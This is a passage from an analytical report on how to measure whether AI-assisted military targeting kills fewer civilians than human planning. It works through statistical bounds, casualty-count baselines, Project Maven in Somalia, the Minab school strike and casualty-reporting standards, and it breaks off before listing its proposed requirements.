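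The model's estimate is close to the household survey's figure of 75,200 violent deaths, and the paper presenting the model describes the agreement as "robust mutual validation". The survey is independent evidence, but the model takes its reporting rates from the capture-recapture study, so the agreement is largely between the survey and that study. UN Women's *Invisible No More* goes further and counts the survey, the model and the capture-recapture study as three independent approaches, when there are really only two.

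UN Women gives no interval for its estimate that more than 38,000 women and girls had been killed by the end of 2025. It multiplied the ministry's figures by 1.69, based on the capture-recapture study's central estimate that the ministry recorded 59% of deaths. The study's interval implies a multiplier between 1.46 and 2.07, or roughly 33,000 to 47,000 women and girls. Even that range is valid only if reporting was as incomplete in late 2025 as in the first nine months of the war, and if the ministry missed the same share of women as of men. Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues, however, use lower reporting rates for women at most ages.

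#### Asking experts

When nobody has made a second count, researchers can ask the people who know the records best. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024), in *The underreported death toll of wars*, surveyed the staff who compile the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish database of deaths in organised violence. The database already gives low and high figures for each event, but these aren't confidence limits. The staff's answers implied an average true toll of about two for events with one recorded death, and about 130 for events with 100. These estimates are informed beliefs about reported events and don't cover unreported ones.

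If the staff are right, a single database can capture different fractions of the deaths from two ways of fighting. Suppose human planners order one large strike with 100 recorded deaths, and an AI-assisted team orders 100 small strikes with one recorded death each. The ratio of recorded deaths is 1, but the expected ratio of actual deaths is 200 ÷ 130, or about 1.5.

### Bounds without assumptions about the missing cases

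An analyst may have no evidence for any distribution. Manski's approach is to start by assuming nothing about the missing cases and see what the data still rule out. It works best for outcomes with a natural limit, such as the share of strikes that killed at least one civilian, which must lie between 0% and 100%. The lowest possible share treats every unknown strike as harmless, and the highest treats every one as harmful:

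known harmful ÷ all strikes ≤ true share ≤ (known harmful + unknown) ÷ all strikes

The gap between the limits is the share of strikes whose outcome is unknown. It doesn't shrink as the number of strikes grows unless investigators also learn what happened in a larger share of them.

| | Strikes | Outcome known | Known to have killed a civilian | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-planned | 1,000 | 700 | 140 | 14–44% |
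| AI-assisted | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9–19% |

Many analysts would assume that the unknown strikes were like the known ones, compare 10% with 20%, and report a ratio of 0.5. Without that assumption, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.20 (9 ÷ 44) to 1.36 (19 ÷ 14). Manski considers the assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is especially doubtful in war, where a strike may go uninvestigated because it destroyed the street.

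A single intermediate assumption is enough to support the claim. Suppose investigators mostly fail to reach the worst-hit places, so the unknown human-planned strikes were at least as likely to kill civilians as the known ones. The human share is then at least 20%, and the ratio can't exceed 0.95 (19 ÷ 20), even if every unknown AI-assisted strike killed someone. A critic can challenge this assumption directly, and might argue that many of the unknown strikes hit empty desert and nobody bothered to visit. Manski's general rule is that stronger assumptions allow stronger conclusions but make them less credible.

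Death counts have no such natural ceiling. If every entry in the invented register is genuine, the human-planned strikes killed at least 100 people, so the ratio is at most 1.20. The register alone gives no useful lower limit on the ratio, because it can't show how many deaths are missing from it.

Several sources can narrow a range if they measure the same thing. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose patients' survival rates must lie between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. In Gaza, the survey's interval implies that the ministry recorded 57–77% of violent deaths, and the capture-recapture interval implies 48–68%. The overlap is 57–68%, which would put the invented conflict's ratio between 0.68 and 0.82. This is only a rough guide, since the studies cover different periods and their intervals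 account only for sampling error. The intervals from the two Iraq surveys do not overlap, so at least one of the surveys rests on a false assumption.

The main complaint about bounds is that they are too wide to use. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried bounds for surveys with missing answers and abandoned them because they were too wide, and assumption-free bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero. I think that is a fair warning about how much to expect from bounds, but it doesn't make the narrower answer true. A sponsor can at least see from the width how many more outcomes investigators need to establish.

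### Why not average the estimates?

Averaging the register's 100 deaths and the survey's 153 gives 126.5 deaths and a ratio of 0.95. This is a 5% improvement, which neither side believes, since one side believes there is a 22% improvement and the other a 20% deterioration. Averaging probabilities also produces a result that neither side holds. The analysts found that the AI does less harm in 74% and 7% of draws, and weighting them equally gives 41%.

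Climate scientists often average their models because the average has tended to match past climate better than the individual models do. Manski replies that this can be a matter of algebra. If the true number of deaths is 153, the register is wrong by 53 and the survey is exactly right, so the mean of their squared errors is about 1,400. The average of the two estimates is wrong by 26.5, which gives a squared error of about 700. This is lower than the mean of the two squared errors, as it always is when estimates differ, but the average is still much less accurate than the survey.

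Averaging makes sense when several samples measure the same quantity by sound methods and differ only by chance. Otherwise, each result should be reported separately, alongside the assumption that produces it. Officials who need a single number can choose their own weights, provided they publish them.

### Ranges wide enough to block any conclusion

A range is easy to abuse because either side can widen it by adding a baseline. If an opponent of military AI added a baseline of 60 deaths to the invented conflict and a supporter added one of 600, the ratio would run from 0.2 to 2. Published estimates can vary even more widely. Vesco and colleagues cite a comparison in which estimates of excess deaths under the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia run from 75,000 to 2.2 million, a 29-fold range. *The Comet Toolbox*, which describes software for comparing analyses of brain scans, warns that poorly justified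 analysis options can hide a plausible effect.

The remedy is to include a baseline in the range only if it comes from a stated method that outsiders can check, covers the right people and period, and holds up against later evidence. The 2006 Iraq survey's estimate of 601,000 violent deaths would probably fail the last test. Analysts can also fix the list of baselines before they see the AI's results, and *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* describes a way to do that. Publishing a ratio for every baseline gives further protection against abuse, because readers can disregard any baseline they reject. The same rules make it harder for analysts to narrow the range by leaving baselines out. VanderWeele and Mathur suspect that researchers tend to report E-values only when these support their conclusions.

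A range that includes 1 can still support a decision. One rule Manski recommends, *minimax regret*, compares how badly each choice could turn out relative to the alternative. With the bounds above, the worst case for choosing AI-assisted strikes is that 19% kill civilians when 14% would have under human planning, a regret of 5 percentage points. The worst case for choosing human planning is 44% instead of 9%, a regret of 35 points. The rule therefore favours AI by a wide margin, although nobody has shown that AI does less harm.

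That answer assumes the same number of strikes either way. If the AI led commanders to strike twice as often, it would produce 18 to 38 deadly strikes for every 100 human-planned strikes, of which 14 to 44 would be deadly. The maximum regret would then be 24 deadly strikes for choosing the AI and 26 for choosing human planners, which leaves little reason to prefer the AI.

### Disputes about definitions

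None of these calculations can settle a dispute about what to count. The American strikes on boats killed more than 200 people, all of whom were civilians under one legal view and none under the other. Assigning each view a 50% probability would produce an expected toll of about 100 civilians, which is wrong under both.

Inclusion rules cause the same problem in databases. Vesco and colleagues note that the Uppsala programme has good evidence from mass graves of how many people died in the Rwandan genocide, but its rules require it to link deaths to particular incidents or perpetrators, which it can't always do. Counting the dead more precisely wouldn't settle whether those deaths belong in the total.

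One result should be calculated for each definition, with the choice between them shown openly. Using the survey's figure for the invented conflict, suppose that 45 of the 153 people killed in human-planned strikes, and 10 of the 120 killed in AI-assisted ones, were members of an armed group who weren't fighting at the time.

| Are inactive members civilians? | Human-planned deaths | AI-assisted deaths | Rate ratio |
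|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 153 | 120 | 0.78 |
| No | 108 | 110 | 1.02 |

The AI-assisted strikes killed far fewer inactive members and about the same number of everyone else. A lawyer who counts inactive members as civilians would see a large benefit to civilians, and one who counts them as lawful targets would see none. Each row still needs its own bias analysis, because the register may have missed a different share of these men than of women and children.

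## Testing the claim that AI targeting spares civilians

Supporters of military AI argue that it will kill fewer civilians than human targeting because software detects more than people do and doesn't panic. One of the few attempts to check this against real strikes used data from Somalia, where civilian deaths per American strike rose by about a third after the Pentagon introduced Project Maven, an AI program. The rise could be due to chance or to looser rules for strikes, so it doesn't show that AI made strikes deadlier or refute the claim that AI spares civilians.

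### Why machines might do better

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that weapons which choose their own targets could save innocent lives. Trabucco and Heller list his six reasons in *Beyond the Ban*. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait for more information even if waiting gets it destroyed, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It doesn't feel hatred, hunger or exhaustion. It will eventually have far better sensors than human eyes, and it can combine information from more sources, faster. It isn't prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to disregard evidence that conflicts with what a soldier expects to see. Finally, a machine working alongside soldiers could report their war crimes.

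Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an idealised person who sees accurately, thinks rationally and keeps emotions under control. He imagines a soldier who comes across children playing with realistic toy guns. A calm soldier might notice that their mother looks frightened, not angry, and lower his weapon. A new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die might well shoot them.

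Heller supports this with experiments. Police officers had to decide as quickly as possible whether to shoot a man holding either a gun or a household object, and they wrongly shot Black men far more often than white men. They could tell guns from other objects equally well whether the man was Black or white, but needed less certainty before they fired at a Black man. Military cadets made more of these errors after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

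These experiments measure human error directly, but they apply best to soldiers who must react within moments. Drone crews and operations centre staff aren't under fire and can often wait for more information, so the fact that a machine has no life to protect gives it little advantage over them. But they still get tired, and their expectations bias what they see.

Trabucco and Heller also point to friendly fire. In the 1991 Gulf War, it caused 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. These figures show that soldiers misidentify targets, but they don't give an error rate, because they are shares of American losses, not of decisions to fire. If the enemy inflicts few losses, a small number of mistakes will make up a large share of the total.

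They also attribute nearly half of civilian casualties in the Afghan war to human misidentification, a figure that is more useful for a baseline. It presumably covers only casualties that American and allied forces caused, since the Taliban killed many civilians deliberately. A system that eliminated misidentification and changed nothing else would then have a rate ratio of slightly more than 0.5. The other casualties would remain because the attackers had identified those targets correctly.

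### Comparing soldiers and machines task by task

Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that nobody has compared soldiers and autonomous weapons systematically. They propose making this comparison for each principle of the law of war. Researchers would list the mental tasks that compliance requires, then measure how well machines and soldiers perform them now, estimate how much each might improve, and work out in which situations each does better.

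In one example, an attacker sees a parked civilian truck carrying building supplies. To spare it, the attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that its load isn't ammunition. Small differences in skill add up over the four steps. If a machine gets each step right 95% of the time and a soldier 90%, and errors at each step are independent, the machine gets all four right 81% of the time and the soldier 66%.

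The second example is a real incident. American soldiers in Afghanistan saw a group of women and girls cutting grass with sickles in an area where the enemy had attacked before. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns, and took the group for men because the women and girls were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all aged between 6 and 17. An AI system wouldn't have been nervous about the earlier attacks, but it would have made the same mistake if it had learned to recognise women by their headscarves.

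The proposed research would measure compliance with the law, which isn't the same as harm. Attackers may lawfully kill some civilians if they expect a large enough military advantage, so a weapon could comply with the law more reliably than soldiers do and still kill more civilians.

High accuracy at recognising objects can also be misleading. Trabucco and Heller cite a security scanner that identifies, with nearly 95% accuracy, the type of weapon carried by a person walking through a doorway. Suppose a military detector correctly classified 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people in a town of 10,000 where 100 people were armed. It would flag 95 armed people and 495 unarmed people as armed, so 84% of those it flagged would be unarmed.

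### Tools that could prevent particular mistakes

A more specific version of the claim comes from CNA, an American research organisation that does work for the military. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) drew on CNA's analysis of several thousand incidents to suggest four uses for AI. Software could watch the area around a target and warn the crew if someone walks into it. It could compare newer images with those used for the original estimate of civilian harm and flag changes, such as extra vehicles beside a building. It could detect that a crew is no longer following the vehicle it started with. It could also detect a red cross or red crescent that the crew has missed. The Australian armed forces have already tested this last use in field experiments.

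The most convincing argument that AI could spare civilians is that each tool addresses a known way attackers kill them by mistake. The tools would add a warning to the existing checks, so they should rarely increase civilian harm unless crews start treating the lack of a warning as proof that no civilians are there.

But the argument applies to tools that militaries have mostly not pursued. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote that they saw no armed forces trying to field capabilities for their value in protecting civilians. According to a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* on the Australian website Inside Story, Maven's developers mainly wanted to prevent deaths among soldiers and don't seem to have paid much attention to civilian casualties. Software built to protect soldiers may also protect civilians, but CNA's analysis isn't evidence that it does.

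### Software that advises people

Arkin, Trabucco and Heller discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them. Project Maven is advisory software that helps commanders find targets but leaves a person to decide whether to attack. Arkin's points about sensors and information also apply to such software, but his points about fear, fatigue and false expectations mostly don't, because the person deciding is still subject to them.

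Better detection can lead to more harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack during the 2019 raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers going home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, a person misjudged who was inside a vehicle that the software had correctly detected, and that might have gone unnoticed without it.

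Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies to Heller that "humans versus machines" is the wrong comparison. Many armed forces intend people and AI to work together, so errors come from both and are hard to separate. Bo quotes a report on Lavender, Israeli software that marks people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to one source in that report, staff often spent only about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was male. Calling this a human decision hides how much the software contributed, but it would also be wrong to call the system an autonomous weapon, because a person could have rejected the target.

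Bo also asks how anyone can compare AI's targeting errors with people's when statistics on human errors are lacking. Bo describes the evidence fairly, but the gap isn't a reason to abandon the comparison. The Swedish mammography trial could be run without deciding which errors belonged to the software, and so could a comparison of targeting teams with and without AI. Bo's article does make claims about the accuracy of the software alone harder to defend, since the same software may do well with a careful team and badly with one that approves everything.

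### Objections about data

In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, an article on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Viveros Álvarez (2024) also warns that poor training data could lead advisory software to single out an ethnic group or treat all civilian men as combatants. If fighters once misused an ambulance, the software might start to treat every ambulance as a target. Viveros Álvarez adds that any advertised success rate could be deceptive, because the accuracy of some systems changes as they learn from new data.

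Most of these examples are hypothetical, and people can make similar mistakes, as General Bolduc's account of men of military age in Somalia suggests. AI systems will surely never be perfect, as the article says, but that doesn't show that they are worse than people.

If a military trains targeting software on its own records of past strikes, the training data may include civilians whom investigators wrongly classed as militants. A test against the same records would then count the software as correct when it repeated those errors. The developer could report high accuracy in good faith, and the errors would show up only if someone checked the records against other evidence.

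### Project Maven in Somalia

According to Manson's book, Maven's computer vision reached Baledogle, a Somali air base where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Airwars and The Intercept compared the two years before its arrival with the two years after. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from their figures, as given in Bot Mutiny.

| | Two years before | Two years after | After ÷ before |
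|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.39 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.16 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.32 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

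The rate ratio of 1.32 is compatible with no change. If every death were an independent event, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.84 to 2.07. But one strike often kills several people, so the deaths are not independent. The proportions in the table imply that about 9 strikes harmed civilians before Maven and at least 31 afterwards. If the deaths were spread evenly over those strikes, the interval would be about 0.6 to 2.8, and wider still if a few strikes caused many of the deaths.

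Counting each harmful strike once, whatever its death toll, avoids the clustering problem. The ratio calculated this way is about 1.4, with an interval from roughly 0.7 to 2.9. Both measures are consistent with harm having fallen by a quarter or having doubled, even before accounting for anything else that changed.

#### What else changed

The most important confounder is the change in the rules for strikes. In March 2017, The New York Times reported that President Trump had designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". Under President Obama, American forces could generally attack suspected al-Shabab members only if they posed a threat to the United States, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. The new directive allowed US Africa Command (AFRICOM) to kill anyone it judged to be a member, with less coordination between military and intelligence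 agencies. It also loosened the requirement of near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians. Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths per strike.

The number of strikes was also rising before Maven arrived. Amnesty International counted at least 35 airstrikes in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, which attributes the increase to Trump's directive. Maven was present for only the last month of 2017, but the looser rules applied for about nine months of the "before" period, so the comparison doesn't neatly separate the old rules from the new ones either.

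The result also depends on how far back the comparison goes. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites Airwars figures of at least 59 civilian deaths in 67 American actions before Trump took office, and at least 134 in 276 actions under him. That is 0.88 deaths per action before and 0.49 after, a ratio of 0.55. Crediting AI with almost halving the rate would be no more justified than claiming that AI raised it, because the first period covers a decade of very different operations and the second includes most of a year without Maven.

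Airwars' counts may have become more complete, too. If it found 50% of civilian deaths before Maven and 66% afterwards, perhaps because more journalists and human rights groups were investigating, that alone would produce a ratio of 1.32. Its figures for the four years probably also include weakly supported reports, because they total at least 104 deaths, while its minimum for the whole period since 2007 is 91 when it counts only better-supported cases. Including weak reports is defensible if their share stayed the same, but nobody has published a breakdown for the two periods. Other forces may also have carried out some of the alleged strikes, a problem New America found in Airwars' data for 2023.

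#### Nobody knows which strikes used AI

Even a perfect count of strikes and deaths would not show whether AI targeting spares civilians, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. If Maven assisted 76 of the 153 later strikes, for example, the 79 deaths could be split between assisted and unassisted strikes in very different ways.

| | Deaths in 77 strikes without AI | Deaths in 76 strikes with AI | Rate with AI ÷ rate without |
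|---|---|---|---|
| Other strikes stayed as deadly as before | 30 | 49 | 1.65 |
| Looser rules made other strikes deadlier | 50 | 29 | 0.59 |

The published data fit two opposite cases. In the first, AI-assisted strikes were 65% deadlier than other strikes. In the second, they were 41% less deadly, although deaths per strike rose overall.

Reports on the technology don't settle the matter. The Intercept, as quoted in Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, put the first Maven models' detection accuracy "below 30 percent" in new terrain. It doesn't say that this figure applies to Somalia, where developers had gathered the thousands of hours of drone footage first used to train the models. A detection rate also shows little about civilian harm unless we know what kinds of errors the software made. Analysts could still spot a truck that the software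 missed, but a herder labelled as a fighter could be killed.

Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. This suggests officials tolerated more risk there, which is another reason not to assume the results would hold elsewhere.

Airwars and The Intercept are right that the data contain no evidence of AI reducing harm. Shabibi reports on Airwars' website that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm", which is accurate about the timing but easy to misread as a claim about the cause. The Intercept more carefully describes it as "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the published parts of its reply include no figures.

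More recent records are no better. American forces bombed Iraq in February 2024, and a senior official later boasted that AI had helped identify targets. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) names Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first civilian known to have died in strikes that officials acknowledged were AI-assisted. Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had played a part. Airwars mentions reports that the strikes also killed up to five medical workers from an Iranian-backed militia. The law protects medics even when they belong to an armed force, but a count limited to civilians might leave them out.

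AFRICOM has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). In 2025, AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. Analysts can therefore count the strikes from official sources, but must rely on outside sources for estimates of civilian harm.

### More strikes can cancel out safer ones

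In Somalia, strikes increased so much that keeping civilian deaths at 25 would have required deaths per strike to fall by 58%, from 0.39 to 0.16. The figures from Afghanistan suggest that such a reduction would be hard to achieve. Eliminating every misidentification there would have cut casualties by slightly less than half, and doubling the number of strikes would have more than cancelled the benefit.

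It isn't clear how much AI contributed to the increase in Somalia. The Intercept considers the rise consistent with Maven's goals, which include finding more targets and speeding up attacks. The looser rules could also explain it, and by Amnesty's counts, strikes were already frequent in 2017.

Speed also matters because it can reduce the time people spend checking each target. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve 180 in an hour. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that militaries are using AI to plan attacks at a speed and scale that can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible, and that choosing to move quickly doesn't excuse them from verifying targets. Viveros Álvarez similarly argues that even a low error rate puts thousands of civilians at risk if the software suggests enough targets.

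Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports the argument that AI could make target vetting faster and more accurate, which would give commanders more confidence that they were limiting civilian harm. Whether this happens depends on how commanders use the time saved. If software halves the time needed to examine a target, a commander can have staff examine each one twice as thoroughly or examine twice as many.

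In the same article, David Deptula, a retired American general, gives a different defence of speed. He says restrictive rules led American forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar early in the war in Afghanistan, and he asks how many people died as a result. A full account of harm would include any deaths a strike prevented, but estimating them means guessing how the war would have gone otherwise, which is far less certain than counting the strike's victims. A military that includes lives saved in the AI's record should also include them in the record of strikes planned without AI.

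Heller supports autonomous weapons but sees a similar danger in them. If machines replace soldiers and kill fewer civilians, democratic governments may find it easier to go to war. He considers this the most persuasive objection to the weapons, but notes that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. A rate per strike can't measure this danger, because the additional deaths would come from wars that might not otherwise have happened.

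### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first weeks, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The deaths and the use of Maven in the wider campaign are well established. Hudson (2026) says in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

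Whether AI contributed to the choice of that target is still disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

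Critics have used the case to argue that targeting has become too fast. At a hearing in Washington in September, they warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A Ukrainian drone developer said the case exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). These explanations are plausible, but people have also planned terrible strikes without any known help from AI, such as the American cruise missile strike that killed 41 civilians in Yemen in 2009.

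If outdated intelligence was the cause, the strike can be used to argue both against AI targeting and for it. Given old information, a fast system will quickly produce wrong targets. But one of the tools CNA proposed, which compares old and new images and flags changes, might have warned someone that the building was in use as a school. The strike is therefore a strong reason to investigate how the target reached the list, whatever one thinks of military AI.

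One incident can't establish a rate. Dividing its 120 deaths by all 13,500 strikes leaves out everyone who died in the other strikes, so the result of 0.009 deaths per strike can't be meaningfully compared with Somalia's 0.39. The incident also doesn't show how often such disasters happen. Even if it were the only one in 13,500 strikes, that would be compatible with a long-run frequency anywhere from about one in 2,400 to one in 530,000. People are also discussing this strike because it was so deadly, and selecting cases for that reason will make any method of targeting look bad.

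The campaign in Iran is also limited as a test of AI because, if Maven supported almost every strike, there were hardly any strikes without it to compare. A comparison with an earlier war would also reflect differences in the enemy, the weapons and the rules.

### What a real test would need

To find out whether AI spares civilians, outside investigators would need access to records that armed forces either don't keep or don't share:

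- a log entry for every strike, made at the time, that states whether the team used AI and for what, such as finding a target, identifying it or estimating civilian harm
- the same information for planned strikes that commanders called off, because a warning that stops an attack leaves no trace in a list of completed ones
- the type of target, the weapon, the location, the time available and the rules in force, so that analysts can compare similar strikes
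- investigations of civilian harm that follow one procedure for all strikes, carried out by people who don't know which ones used AI
- enough strikes without AI, from the same campaign and period, to serve as a concurrent control.

Detecting a difference in harm requires data on many strikes. Suppose 1 in 7 strikes harms civilians without AI, as in Somalia before Maven. For an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in that rate, researchers would need about 2,150 strikes with AI and the same number without. For a reduction of half, they would need about 290 of each. The war in Iran involved enough strikes for either test, but almost all of them used AI. Somalia had too few for either, with only 64 before Maven.

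An army could run a randomised trial of a tool that only adds a warning, such as CNA's alert for approaching civilians, even though it can't randomise its bombing. If it can't equip every unit at once, it could choose at random which units receive the alert first and compare them with the others for some months. All units would keep their existing checks. Researchers could measure how often crews delay or cancel an attack after a warning, which would show whether crews act on the warnings long before there was enough data on deaths. Only investigations of the strikes that went ahead could show whether fewer civilians were dying.

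## Standards for building and reporting the baseline

Road safety researchers, casualty recorders and public health agencies have each written rules for the comparisons or counts they publish. Together, these rules cover most of what is needed to support the general claim that AI causes less harm than people, although none was designed for that purpose and each omits something necessary.

### What existing standards ask for

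#### Driverless cars

The closest existing standard is the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist for comparing driverless vehicles with human drivers. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) divides its 15 recommendations into required and recommended items. Researchers must deal with differences in crash reporting, prefer methods that understate the vehicle's safety, and describe their work in enough detail for someone with the same data to repeat it. They must also ask a specific question, such as whether a system has fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than people driving in the same area. Asking whether it is "safer than human drivers" is too broad.

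RAVE recommends reporting crashes per mile because miles per crash can mislead. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash where people drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where people drive 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than people and the second has 50% fewer. Tesla reported its Autopilot figures in miles per crash.

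The RAVE checklist recommends but does not require adjusting for differences in exposure, such as road type or time of day. It has no item on whether researchers register their plan in advance, share individual cases or declare their interests. Seven of its 15 authors worked for companies developing automated vehicles, four of them for Waymo. They disclosed this on the first page, but a study could satisfy the whole checklist without doing the same. RAVE also doesn't cover systems that share control with a person, so it is little help for evaluating software that advises a military commander.

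Teoh and colleagues, two of whom helped write RAVE, ended their IIHS study with requests for better data. They want the American regulator, NHTSA, to:

- identify one main record for each crash
- stop companies from redacting entire crash descriptions
- adopt the injury scale that police databases use
- record whether software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control just before impact
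- require mileage by month, place and type of supervision.

They consider their method of reading every crash description unsustainable. Another analysis that ran only six months longer had to classify nearly 50% more incidents. As of July 2026, no national rule required companies to report mileage. Even if NHTSA granted every request, companies would still write their own crash descriptions, and nobody would know how far people drive on slow streets or after dark.

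#### Deaths in war

Every Casualty Counts, a British charity, launched the Standards for Casualty Recording in November 2016. They followed several years of consultation with casualty recorders, the Red Cross, UN staff and others, according to the charity's *Ten years of the Standards for Casualty Recording*. Of the 58 standards, 24 are things recorders "must" do and 34 are things they "should" do. Recorders must set clear rules for whom to include, prevent double counting, plan for conflicting sources and say when they haven't fully confirmed an event. They must also publish their definitions and keep the description of their methods up to date, according to the charity's *Having a transparent methodology*.

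Brealey (2020), in *Practitioner Conformance with the Standards for Casualty Recording*, audited four casualty recorders, including Airwars. Only 15 of the 58 standards were fully met by all four. Two published just a general overview of their methods, and none had a scale for rating the reliability of sources. All four had changed their definitions or categories since they started, but hadn't publicised the changes as clearly as they should have under the standards. That could distort a comparison of civilian deaths before and after an army adopts AI, because a new category can be mistaken for a change in harm. The four already knew the standards and had agreed to the audit, so other recorders may do worse.

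Two groups can meet the standards and still publish different totals, because each chooses its own definitions. Every Casualty Counts' *Rules that casualty recorders apply to assigning status* lists several ways to settle whether someone was a civilian, including publishing a range, following the majority of sources and giving priority to certain sources. Suppose three witnesses say that six people killed at a roadblock were traders, and an army statement says they were fighters. A recorder would report 0–6 civilians if it publishes a range, six if it follows the majority, and zero if it gives priority to the army.

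Under the UN human rights office's *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019), a recorder should normally find two more independent sources for each piece of information, or one more if the original source has reliable first-hand knowledge. Several newspapers repeating one news agency's story don't count as independent. Recorders must also state their standard of proof and any presumptions, such as treating everyone killed in the bombing of a market as a civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. The UN's preferred standard is "reasonable grounds to believe", while the Pentagon asks whether its forces "more likely than not" harmed civilians, so an analyst who combines their figures is mixing two standards of proof.

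Strict verification also makes a count miss more deaths. In Syria, recorders included a killing only if they had the victim's first name, family name and father's name, and the date and place of death. OHCHR warns that excluding unidentified people can bias the count, for instance if most of them are women and children.

The guidance sets out minimum data for each incident, including the place, date, number of casualties, cause, victims' status and alleged perpetrator. It lists the intended target and the means of attack as desirable but not required. Neither list includes how many attacks a force carried out or whether software helped choose the target. Records that meet the guidance can therefore be used to count deaths, but not to calculate deaths per strike.

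#### Health estimates

GATHER, the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting, covers figures that researchers derive from several imperfect sources, as they do for most war death tolls. A working group convened by the World Health Organization published its 18-item checklist in 2016. Under the checklist, researchers should list their funders, explain how they chose their sources, identify data with important biases, and say how others can obtain their code. They should give a measure of uncertainty and state which kinds of uncertainty it leaves out. UN Women's estimate for Gaza would fail that item because it has no uncertainty interval.

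GATHER and STREAM are standards for reporting, so poor work can comply with either if it is described fully. GATHER also has no specific guidance on deciding who caused a death, which is a large part of the dispute over deaths in war. The checklist by Wei and colleagues covers tests of people, not records of harm.

#### Margulies's benchmarks

*Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies 2023) examines what armed forces do to prevent harm. The law of war requires a person planning an attack to take feasible precautions. If bad supply management leaves a unit with blurry video, the planner who relies on it may have done nothing unlawful, even if sharper video would have shown civilians at the target. Margulies argues that states already have a legal duty to fix such failures, and proposes using benchmarks to do so.

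To prepare a "civilian impact statement", a state would set goals, assess how a policy would affect civilians, explain its choices and invite comments from other agencies and outside groups. The statement could be a good place to record, before a new targeting tool enters service, the baseline the military will compare it with.

The benchmarks would consist mainly of best practices, possibly supplemented by numbers. They would also be meant to preserve or restore "past superior performance", but a state can't identify its best past performance without a sound record of civilian harm. A RAND report that Margulies cites found that the American military lacked the structures to monitor trends in civilian harm.

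### A combined standard

The ten requirements below are this report's own synthesis, and no organisation has adopted them. They apply to anyone who claims that an AI system causes more or less harm than people.

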